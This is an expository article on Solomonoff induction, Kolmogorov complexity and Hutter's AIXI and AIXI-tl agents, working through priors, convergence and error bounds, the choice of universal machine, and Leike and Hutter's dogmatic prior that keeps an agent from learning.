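# Solomonoff induction and AIXI-tl: what time-bounded universal agents can and cannot learn

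## Agents, environments and programs

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, drops the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the same weighting to choose actions. No computer can carry out either procedure exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce output. Hutter therefore also defined AIXI-tl, which uses only programs of length at most l and running time at most t per cycle, so a computer could run it in principle. How much such a bounded agent can learn depends partly on its starting assumptions, partly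 on limits that hold for every computer, and partly on Hutter's design.

### Acting in cycles

In Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent performs an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions are its motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

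The history is the complete record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and action. These definitions allow what happens in cycle 1000 to depend on an action in cycle 3, and they allow one wrong action to end all later reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, usually assume that neither can happen.

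The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward. If it runs forever, that total may be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing policies. One remedy is a horizon, where the agent counts only the rewards up to some cycle. Another is a discount, which multiplies a reward k cycles ahead by γᵏ, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1.

The choice of horizon or discount affects behaviour. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another brings nothing now and 0.5 in each of the next three cycles. An agent that looks one cycle ahead takes the first action, while one that looks four cycles ahead takes the second, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second action is worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 1.22, so the agent still takes it. With γ = 0.5 it is worth only about 0.44, so the agent takes the first. A discount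 also acts as a soft horizon. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 cycles account for 99 per cent of the total weight, so the agent has almost no reason to learn anything that increases its reward only after a hundred cycles.

### Programs and their length

Solomonoff and Hutter consider only environments that a program can describe. They model a computer as a Turing machine, a device with a finite table of rules and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols one square at a time. The symbol it is reading and its internal state determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a coded description of that machine. A program is an input that makes the universal machine do a particular job, and its length is the number of bits in it.

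In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and a deterministic environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape. An environment program is a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts, and it serves as one hypothesis about the world.

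The programs must also be self-delimiting, meaning that their own bits show where they end, so no program can be the beginning of another. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, uses a simple code with this property, which writes as many ones as the string has bits, then a zero, then the string itself. The string 101 becomes 1110101, where the three ones before the first zero show that three more bits follow it. This code roughly doubles the length of the string. Using it to encode only the string's length, and then writing the string itself, adds only about 40 bits to a million-bit string.

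The requirement that no program is the beginning of another lets us turn program lengths into probabilities. If the universal machine reads coin flips as input, the chance that they spell out a given program of l bits is 2⁻ˡ, which is 1 in 1024 for ten bits and about one in a million for twenty. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Because of the requirement, no two programs can come up in the same series of flips, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The Solomonoff prior, the weighting used in both Solomonoff induction and AIXI, is based on these probabilities.

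### Kolmogorov complexity

Some strings have much shorter descriptions than others, and Kolmogorov complexity measures the difference. Of all the programs that make the universal machine print a string x and halt, take the shortest. The number of bits in it is K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is the universal machine and ℓ(p) the length of the program p in bits.

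A string of a million ones can be produced by a program containing only an instruction to repeat and the number one million, which fit in about 30 bits, so its complexity K is tiny compared with its length. For a string that records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string, so K is about a million. This is because short programs are scarce. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Some strings look random but have short programs, such as the binary digits of π.

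Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. A program for one machine can consist of an interpreter for a second machine followed by the second machine's shortest program for the string, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of an interpreter. This difference hardly matters for strings of millions of bits, but it can matter a great deal for short strings and for an agent in its first few cycles.

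No program computes K. Catt, who verified the proof with an automated theorem prover, argues by contradiction. If a program for K existed, one could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least m. This second program would contain a search routine of some fixed length c, plus the number m, which takes roughly 2 log₂ m bits. For m equal to one million, the total is about c + 40 bits. So for large enough m, a program of far fewer than m bits would print a string that no program shorter than m bits can print.

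One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and using the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x and halted. This estimate eventually reaches K(x), but one cannot in general tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x and halt.

### Weighing hypotheses

A learner that does not know which program describes its environment has to consider several. A Bayesian learner treats each program as a hypothesis and starts by giving it a weight equal to its prior, the probability it has before any data. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to 1. The new weights are the posterior probabilities. To predict, the learner averages the predictions of all hypotheses using their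 current weights, and this weighted average is called a Bayesian mixture.

Suppose a learner assigns prior 0.2 to the hypothesis that every bit in a sequence is 1, and prior 0.8 to the hypothesis that a fair coin produces the bits. The first bits it sees are all ones.

| Ones seen so far | Mixture probability of that run | Posterior of "every bit is 1" | Predicted chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
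| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

After two ones the hypotheses are equally probable, since the coin had a one-in-four chance of producing them and 0.8 × ¼ equals 0.2. After ten ones, "every bit is 1" is almost certain. A single zero would still rule it out, because the hypothesis gives that bit probability 0. Its posterior would then stay at 0 however many ones followed.

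A hypothesis with prior zero also stays at zero whatever the data, and Leike points out how bad this is if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the bits alternate, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The learner in the example becomes certain of the fair coin after the first zero and gives every later bit a probability of one half, although the sequence is perfectly predictable. A learning problem is realisable if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. The alternating sequence is not realisable for this learner, and the obvious remedy is to give it many more hypotheses.

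### Missing probability, and numbers one can only approach

Ordinarily, the probability that a sequence begins with 1 equals the probability that it begins with 10 plus the probability that it begins with 11. When the hypotheses are programs, the sum can be smaller. Hutter (2000) explains in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* that a program may print 1 and then stop, or compute for ever without printing anything more, so its weight goes to neither continuation. Suppose a toy machine uses coin flips to select one of three programs. With probability ½ it selects one that prints ones for ever, with probability ¼ one that prints zeros for ever, and with probability ¼ one that prints a single 1 and nothing more. The probability that the sequence begins with 1 is ¾, but the probabilities for 11 and 10 are ½ and 0. The difference of ¼ is the weight of the third program.

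A semimeasure is a probability assignment that permits such losses. It assigns the empty string a probability of at most 1, and every string at least the total probability of its one-symbol continuations. If both conditions hold with equality, the semimeasure is an ordinary probability measure.

Nobody can simply delete the silent programs in advance, because no general method identifies them. This is why the theory needs to distinguish several ways in which a machine can get at a number:

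- A function is computable if some program, given an input and a desired accuracy, halts with a value that accurate.
- It is lower semicomputable if some program produces ever better lower bounds that converge to the value, without announcing how close they are.
- It is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the value, perhaps from both sides, though one cannot in general tell when they have settled.

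The probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints a string beginning with x is lower semicomputable. One can approximate it from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. The sum never decreases, but a program whose output appears later can always raise it. Lower semicomputable and limit computable quantities both belong to the arithmetical hierarchy. An ordinary Turing machine cannot even approximate quantities above the limit computable level, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

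### Observations and steps

Data efficiency concerns the number of observations a learner needs, and computation time is the number of steps its machine must take. A problem can require a great deal of computation but few observations, or the reverse. Perfect chess play requires no observations beyond the rules and the position on the board, because a search through all possible continuations would find the best move, but that search would take too long. For a slot machine with unknown odds, the arithmetic is trivial, but no amount of computation can reveal the odds until somebody pulls the lever.

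Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how many steps a program takes to run. A table of the best move in every chess position has low complexity because a short program containing the rules and a search procedure can generate it, but no existing computer could finish running that program.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates a sequence of bits and, for simplicity, that all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits are programs that keep printing bits. A learner runs all of them, discards each program once it has been wrong, and predicts whatever most of the remaining programs predict. Each time the learner errs, at least half of the remaining programs were wrong and are discarded, so it errs at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. This method uses data very efficiently, but the computation is infeasible. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, so a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would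 need about 40,000 years to advance each of them by one step.

The strongest claims for universal agents concern only how much data they need. In his 2003 exposition, Hutter calls an agent universally optimal if no program can learn significantly faster "in terms of interaction cycles", and he considers sequence prediction universally solved only if computation is ignored. Practical algorithms have often used more data to save computation. Leike observed in 2016 that most reinforcement learning algorithms then in use did not model the environment, since methods that do tend to need less data but more computation. AIXI-tl limits computation, but its computation time is still impractical because it grows in proportion to t · 2ˡ.

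### Chronology

Solomonoff defined his universal prior in 1964, and in 1978 he proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable probability distribution generates the data. Hutter's technical report of December 2000 combined this theory with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions with consequences over time. It presented AIXI and its bounded version under the names AIξ and AIξᵗˡ, and left the details to a longer report of the same year. Hutter published his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005. Hutter, Quarel and Catt published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024, and Catt's 2022 thesis contains an adapted version of its first chapter.

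## Solomonoff induction and the hypotheses it covers

The learner that considered only "every bit is 1" and "a fair coin" could never learn an alternating sequence. Solomonoff's remedy was to admit every program as a hypothesis. Suppose a universal machine U reads fair coin flips as its input. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. Each program contributes the chance that the flips spell it out, so

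M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x\*,

where the star means that the output begins with x and may continue in any way. These programs need not halt. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, specify which ones count: p consists of exactly the bits that the machine has read when it prints the last bit of x. This ensures that no program on the list is the beginning of another.

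After seeing the data x, the learner assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. Among programs whose output begins with x, this is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to those that output 1 next.

### An example with four programs

Suppose a toy machine has only four programs that print anything.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1111111… |
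| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1010101… |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1101101… |
| D | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1101000… |

All other sequences of coin flips make the machine run without producing output, so the four programs' weights total 15/32. Suppose the data are the first six bits of C, 110110. The next table gives the probability of each bit just before it arrives and each program's share of the weight just after it arrives.

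| Bit | Probability beforehand | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/32 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 11/15 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 3/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that always predicts the more likely digit makes one mistake, at the third bit, where program A still has most of the weight. The six probabilities multiply to 1/16, which is the weight of C. If we count each factor of ½ as one bit of surprise, the learner's total surprise is 4 bits, the length of C, and it stays there however long C runs.

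On a real universal machine, no program's share of the weight ever reaches 1, because some programs agree with C for, say, a million bits before diverging from it, and they keep a little weight until then.

### Programs that use chance

Although each program is deterministic, the prior also covers random data. The first part of the input can describe a machine T, and T can use the remaining coin flips as random numbers. Troiani and Murfet call such programs samplers. The simplest sampler copies the remaining flips to the output. If its copy instruction is 20 bits long, it contributes 2⁻²⁰ · 2⁻ⁿ to the probability of every n-bit string. The factor 2⁻ⁿ is the string's probability under a fair coin, and 2⁻²⁰ is a fixed weight.

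If we group the programs by the machine they describe, we arrive at the second definition, which goes back to Leonid Levin. The universal mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν. Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates the probabilities of ν from below.

M and ξ agree up to a multiplicative constant, meaning that the ratio M(x)/ξ(x) stays between two fixed positive numbers for all strings x. If those numbers are 1/8 and 8, the total surprise of the two predictors never differs by more than 3 bits, even over a billion bits of data, although they may disagree sharply about a particular bit. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that if we allow any computable weights in ξ instead of requiring 2^(−K(ν)), the resulting mixtures are exactly the priors M that we get by varying the universal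 machine.

### Why the class includes semimeasures

It would seem more natural to average only over computable probability measures, which lose no probability along the way. That average exists, but it is not computable, so it falls outside the class it averages. (The reason is Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument, which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.)

Sterkenburg explains how semimeasures avoid this problem by comparing them with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that are defined for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined for every input, but it would differ from each fₙ at the input n, so it could not be on the list. No program can therefore produce such a list. If we also include functions whose programs run forever on some inputs, a program can list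 them all by listing all programs. The contradiction disappears because g may have no value at the input where it would have had to differ from the function on the list.

The same holds for machines that print sequences. A program can list all of them if we include those that stop printing, but then their probabilities form semimeasures. We can approximate ξ, the mixture of the whole list, from below, as we can with M, so ξ is lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it mixes over.

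Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the data, or even the universe, will end. Sterkenburg considers it mainly a formal necessity. He suggests that if binary sequences can encode any prediction problem, the data could encode such an ending too.

### Dominance

All the terms in the universal mixture are positive or zero, so dropping all but one of them cannot increase the sum. Therefore

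ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

for every string x and every ν in the class. This property is dominance. For a hypothesis with a 100-bit description, it means that ξ gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This fraction is tiny, but it does not shrink as data accumulate, and that is enough to bound the total error.

Suppose first that a 100-bit program prints the data without using chance. M gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This probability is the product of the probabilities the learner gave to each digit, so the total surprise is at most 100 bits. Each time the learner predicts the likelier digit and is wrong, the actual digit had a probability of at most ½, which adds at least one bit of surprise. The learner therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. The learner that eliminates 100-bit programs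 by majority vote has the same limit, but it must know the program's length in advance.

When the learner gives probability a to the bit that actually comes next, its error on that bit is 1 − a. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) shows that these errors add up to at most K ln 2, because 1 − a ≤ −ln a. When K is 100 bits, the limit is 69.3. In the example with four programs, the true program has 4 bits, so the limit is 2.77, and the actual total is 1.86.

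### When the data are random

Now let a computable probability measure μ generate the data. The aim is no longer to predict every bit correctly but to give each bit the probability that μ gives it. The derivation again begins with dominance:

1. For every string x, dominance gives μ(x)/ξ(x) ≤ 2^(K(μ)), so the logarithm of this ratio is at most K(μ) ln 2. Its average over all strings that μ can generate has the same limit.
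2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per bit. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the two predictions, a measure of how much worse ξ predicts that bit than μ does.
3. For a single bit, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to a 1.

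Putting these together, the expected sum of the squared differences satisfies

Σₜ E[(ξ(1 | data before t) − μ(1 | data before t))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ).

Solomonoff proved this bound in 1978, and the form given here is Hutter's. For predictions with M, the bound uses K(μ) plus a constant that depends only on the universal machine.

For a distribution with a 100-bit description, the limit is 34.7. The sum has infinitely many terms, so it can stay below 34.7 only if the squared differences tend to zero. The predictions of ξ therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. A difference of more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of bits with errors this large is at most about 3,500. These errors can occur anywhere in the sequence, so a learner cannot tell from the bound when its predictions have become reliable.

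### Counting mistakes

Most users of a prediction want to know how often it will be wrong. The natural standard is an ideal predictor that knows μ and always chooses the likelier digit. Let E be the number of mistakes it is expected to make. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter proved that Solomonoff prediction makes E + O(√E) mistakes, meaning that the excess grows no faster than a multiple of the square root of E. His 2003 exposition gives the excess as at most

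2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(E · ln 2 · K(μ)).

Suppose K(μ) is 100 bits and the ideal predictor is wrong about one bit in ten.

| Bits predicted | Expected mistakes of the ideal predictor | Limit for Solomonoff prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 405 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,665 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 105,404 |

After a million bits, the learner's error rate is at most 10.54 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the ideal predictor. The bound is uninformative after only a hundred bits, because it allows 201 mistakes in 100 predictions.

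The same formula holds when some mistakes are worse than others, provided that each loss lies between 0 and 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses the example of a patient with a 10 per cent chance of cancer. If the loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient, the expected loss is 0.1 without treatment and 0.009 with it. The best decision is therefore to treat the patient, even though the patient probably doesn't have cancer. In the long run, a learner that minimises expected loss under ξ will have an average loss per decision no higher than that of a learner that knows the true probabilities.

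In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter constructs classes of hypotheses for which no predictor can improve on these bounds without knowing μ. He also proves that the mixture is Pareto optimal, meaning that no predictor does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality is a fairly weak property, since a predictor can have it and still do badly in the environments we care about.

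### Data that no program generates

All these convergence results assume that the true distribution belongs to the class. A hypothetical world could contain a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program will ever halt. The oracle goes through all programs in order and prints 1 for each one that halts and 0 for each one that does not. No program can print this sequence, because such a program would solve the halting problem, so the sequence is not among Solomonoff's deterministic hypotheses.

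The learner nevertheless predicts it rather well. Given the number of the first million programs that halt, which fits in 20 bits, one can find out which ones halt by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped. The rest never will. A program made up of a fixed routine and about 20 bits of data can therefore print the first million answers. If the routine takes 500 bits, the learner makes at most about 520 mistakes in a million predictions. Doubling the number of answers adds only about one more bit, so mistakes become very rare, though they never stop entirely.

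The oracle could also give its answers in compressed form. Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and its first n binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. No program much shorter than n bits can print those digits. Neither a computable predictor nor Solomonoff's learner can predict the digits of Ω any better than coin tosses. Someone with access to the oracle could predict every digit.

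Dominance still gives a guarantee in such a world, because the inequality holds for every string, whatever produced it. If we measure a predictor's loss by its total surprise in bits, the loss of ξ exceeds that of any computable predictor ν by at most K(ν) bits. For example, a predictor with a 100-bit description can never beat ξ by more than 100 bits, even if an adversary chooses the data. On the digits of Ω, ξ therefore does almost as well as a predictor that gives each digit a probability of ½, and no computable predictor can do much better than that.

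Sterkenburg distinguishes this guarantee, which he calls optimality, from reliability, or convergence to the truth. Reliability requires nature to be computable, and he cites the statistician Schervish's remark that nature may not share the computational limits of statisticians. Optimality requires only that the rival methods be computable, but it concerns total loss and does not imply that ξ converges on every sequence where some rival does.

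Solomonoff induction can sometimes predict well even when the true distribution is outside its class. Hutter shows that if the class contains a distribution whose total relative entropy from the true one never exceeds a constant c, the bound on the predictor's total relative entropy rises by only c. A more ordinary case is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable real number. For a broad family of statistical models with continuous parameters, Troiani and Murfet construct a single machine that selects the parameters more and more finely as it prints. Its probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian average over all parameter values. For a model with one unknown parameter, such as the coin's bias, their theorem implies that the learner's excess loss after n tosses is at most about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. The part that grows with n is about 10 bits after a million tosses.

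### The choice of universal machine

Every bound so far contains K(μ), and changing the universal machine can raise K(μ) by up to the length of an interpreter. That length does not depend on the data, so its effect per bit vanishes as the data grow, but it can be arbitrarily large.

For instance, take an ordinary universal machine U and build a machine V that first reads 1,000 random bits. If they match a fixed password, V passes the rest of its input to U. Otherwise, it prints those bits and copies the rest of its input. V is universal because any program for U runs on V when the password is put before it. But if a learner using V sees only zeros, it gives each new zero a probability of about one half for roughly the first thousand bits. The hypothesis "always 0" starts with a weight of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and overtakes the hypothesis of a fair coin only after that. With a password of a million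 bits, the learner would need about a million observations to learn the same pattern.

So universality alone doesn't constrain the predictions for a data set of fixed size. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given finite length. Sterkenburg adds that for any two fixed machines, the complexities they assign to a sequence, divided by its length, converge as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like.

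A predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicted, so it eventually sees enough data to overcome a bad prior. But an agent that chooses its own actions may never see the data it needs to do this.

### Does it justify induction?

Sterkenburg thinks that Solomonoff induction does not solve the problem of induction, the question of what entitles us to draw conclusions about the future from the past, although advocates have claimed that it does. If they mean that the method converges to the truth, they are assuming something about the world, namely that the data come from a source in the class. If they mean that it matches every method available to us, then it should be available too, and it is not computable. One could widen "available" to include everything that a computation can approach in the limit, but a forecaster must stop the approximation to issue a forecast. If a computable rule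 decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer universal.

He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The convergence proof uses dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have positive weight. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) determine the size of the bound, but other positive weights would also give convergence. Moreover, "simple" means having a short description on the chosen machine, and any prior favours short descriptions in a suitably chosen code.

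This objection holds for convergence in the limit but is weaker against the finite bounds. With these weights, a hypothesis that we can describe in 100 bits adds at most 100 bits of loss, while with arbitrary positive weights it might add a billion. But the description length depends on the machine used to measure it, so the choice of machine still needs a defence.

Defenders have replied that real systems can approximate the ideal, and that learners with different machines will come to agree. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argues that defenders cannot use both replies. The uncomputable predictors come to agree when a computable distribution generates the data, but two computable approximations may disagree forever. Sterkenburg concludes that every learner we can build has restrictive assumptions, and that we would do better to examine those assumptions than to aim for universality.

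### Induction from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that learning needs an assumption that does not come from the data. They illustrate this with an unknown function that maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range. Suppose we learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these values, split equally among the 19 possible outputs at 0. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0 there, while the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits the data equally well and gives 9. Past success with simple functions does not justify choosing a simple one here, because expecting that success to continue is also an induction.

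They start from what the predictor already has, which they call its information vantage point, instead of looking for a machine that measures simplicity absolutely. They model this vantage point as a second input tape, q, which might hold a snapshot of a computer's files and of the web. The prior M^q favours programs that are short when they can look things up on q. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. If the predictor has access to a better programming language, q can also hold an interpreter for it, so the choice of the original machine matters much less.

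Their main theorem compares M^q with a rival whose complete code, including any data built into it, is p. On any data x, whatever their source, the loss of M^q exceeds the rival's by at most

log [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ]

plus a constant that depends only on the reference machine. Here M^(p,q) is the prior of a predictor that can read both p and q. The logarithm measures how much the rival's code would help somebody who already has q to predict x. It is large for a program that contains next year's sports results, and near zero for a program that contains a billion random bits, although both may be very long. They also prove that a program running from the same vantage point cannot, on average, create more of this helpful information than its own length, up to a constant. To do much better than M^q, a rival must therefore contain information about the data that the predictor had no way to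 get.

This justifies the choice of machine better than any appeal to simplicity as such, because it ties the machine to the resources the predictor has. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the predictions will be accurate, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. Sterkenburg's objection that we cannot use the optimal method still stands, because M^q is as uncomputable as M. Ebtekar and colleagues treat M^q as an ideal for unlimited computation and do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and data.

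## AIXI and what it can fail to learn with unlimited computation

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to an agent whose actions affect the data it receives. It uses a universal mixture of environment programs to assign probabilities to any percepts after any actions, and a planning procedure called expectimax to find the action with the highest expected reward.

### The formula

For an agent with a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI's action in cycle k is

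aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) ].

Here aᵢ, eᵢ and rᵢ are the action, percept and reward of cycle i, and each operator ranges over the symbol in parentheses after it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all environment programs q that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when they read the actions a₁…aₘ. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the mixture does not try to predict.
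- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from the present cycle to the end.
- Σ(eₘ) adds up the results for all possible last percepts, and max(aₘ) picks the last action for which this sum is highest.
- The remaining pairs of max and Σ do the same for each earlier cycle, back to the present one, where argmax returns the action itself instead of its value. If two actions tie, AIXI may take either.

AIXI learns by eliminating programs, and its formula contains no separate learning rule. The actions and percepts before cycle k are fixed, so a program that would have produced different percepts contributes nothing to the sum, and fewer programs remain as the history grows.

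The lifetime m must be finite, or the agent must discount its rewards. In Hutter's example, an agent can earn l days of holiday by first working for √l days, and it receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With an infinite lifetime and no discount, one more day of work always earns a longer holiday, so even an agent that knows this environment perfectly works forever and receives a total reward of 0.

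### One choice, worked out

Suppose there are only two environment programs and two actions, L and R, and the agent has two cycles left.

| Program | Length | Weight | Reward for L | Reward for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the agent starts with L, it receives 0.4 under both programs, so it learns nothing. Its best second action is L again, for a total of 0.8. Weighting this total by 1/4 + 1/8 gives 0.30.

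If it starts with R, the reward identifies the program. A reward of 0 leaves only A, so the agent takes L next and ends with 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10. A reward of 1 leaves only B, so it takes R again and ends with 2, which contributes 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. The sum is 0.35, so AIXI starts with R. (Dividing both sums by the total weight of 3/8 gives the expected rewards, 0.93 and 0.80.)

R is the better start only because the alternation of max and Σ lets the agent choose its second action after seeing the first reward. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, the best plan would be L twice, which scores 0.30, compared with 0.275 for one of each and 0.25 for R twice. AIXI therefore explores without being instructed to, because its expected reward already includes the value of information. With only one cycle left, the information would be useless, and AIXI would take L, which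 scores 0.15 compared with 0.125 for R.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with adding a novelty bonus, a common way of making a learning agent explore. AIXI gives up immediate reward for information only when it expects the information to raise its later reward, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough. This is efficient if its beliefs about the untried actions are roughly right.

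### Accurate predictions on one path

Dominance carries over from Solomonoff induction to the mixture of environments, and so does convergence, but only in a limited form. Let μ be the true environment, and let V stand for expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If AIXI follows its policy π, then with probability 1

V(π in ξ) − V(π in μ) → 0

as the history grows. In other words, AIXI eventually predicts correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. This is on-policy convergence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that it does not in general cover actions that AIXI never takes.

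Suppose B is the true program in the example above, and the agent always looks only one cycle ahead. It takes L in every cycle and receives 0.4, as A and B both predict. Their weights therefore stay at two to one, and the agent's estimate of the reward for R stays at one third, although R would give 1 every time. After a thousand cycles, the agent has predicted every percept correctly but has collected a total reward of 400 instead of 1,000.

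Hutter recognised in 2003 that AIXI needs accurate estimates for the alternatives, as well as for the action it takes, to choose as an informed agent would. He proved a result for environments where the error about the alternatives is at most a fixed multiple of the error about the action taken, but noted that some relevant environments lack this property.

Acting can also require far more data than predicting. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent must find the only one of N possible actions that gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. If there are 2²⁰ actions, about 20 bits specify the right one, but each failure rules out only one action. An agent that tries them in any deterministic order may therefore fail 1,048,575 times before finding it. By contrast, a predictor whose hypothesis is 20 bits long makes at most 20 mistakes. So K(μ), which bounds a predictor's losses, gives no useful bound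 on an agent's.

### A prior that prevents learning

A longer horizon would have cured the agent that always took L, since it would then have paid to test R. Leike and Hutter construct a prior for which this remedy fails. They take any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", and define an environment ν as follows:

1. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the universal mixture ξ.
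2. Once the agent deviates from π, ν pays 0 for ever.

Since ξ is lower semicomputable and π is computable, ν is lower semicomputable and belongs to AIXI's class of environments. A mixture that gives ν a weight of 0.9 and the original mixture ξ a weight of 0.1 still gives every environment in the class positive weight, so it is also universal. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and following π brings an expected 0.2 per cycle. If AIXI deviates, it expects at most

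0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

per cycle, even if it assumes the best possible outcome in the ordinary mixture. It therefore follows π.

The next percept does not change this. If ξ gives the percept a probability of 0.3, ν gives it 0.3 as well, so the new weight of ν is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.9.

The same happens in every later cycle. As long as the expected value of following π stays above 0.1, AIXI never deviates from π and never receives any evidence against ν. The right-hand button may actually give a reward of 1 every time. A single press would then refute ν, because ν assigns probability 0 to any reward after a deviation.

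The change to the prior is small if we measure it in bits. Dividing the weight of every ordinary environment by ten is equivalent to making its program about 3.3 bits longer. This would add at most 3.3 bits to a Solomonoff learner's total surprise over all future data, but it can make AIXI permanently lose most of the available reward.

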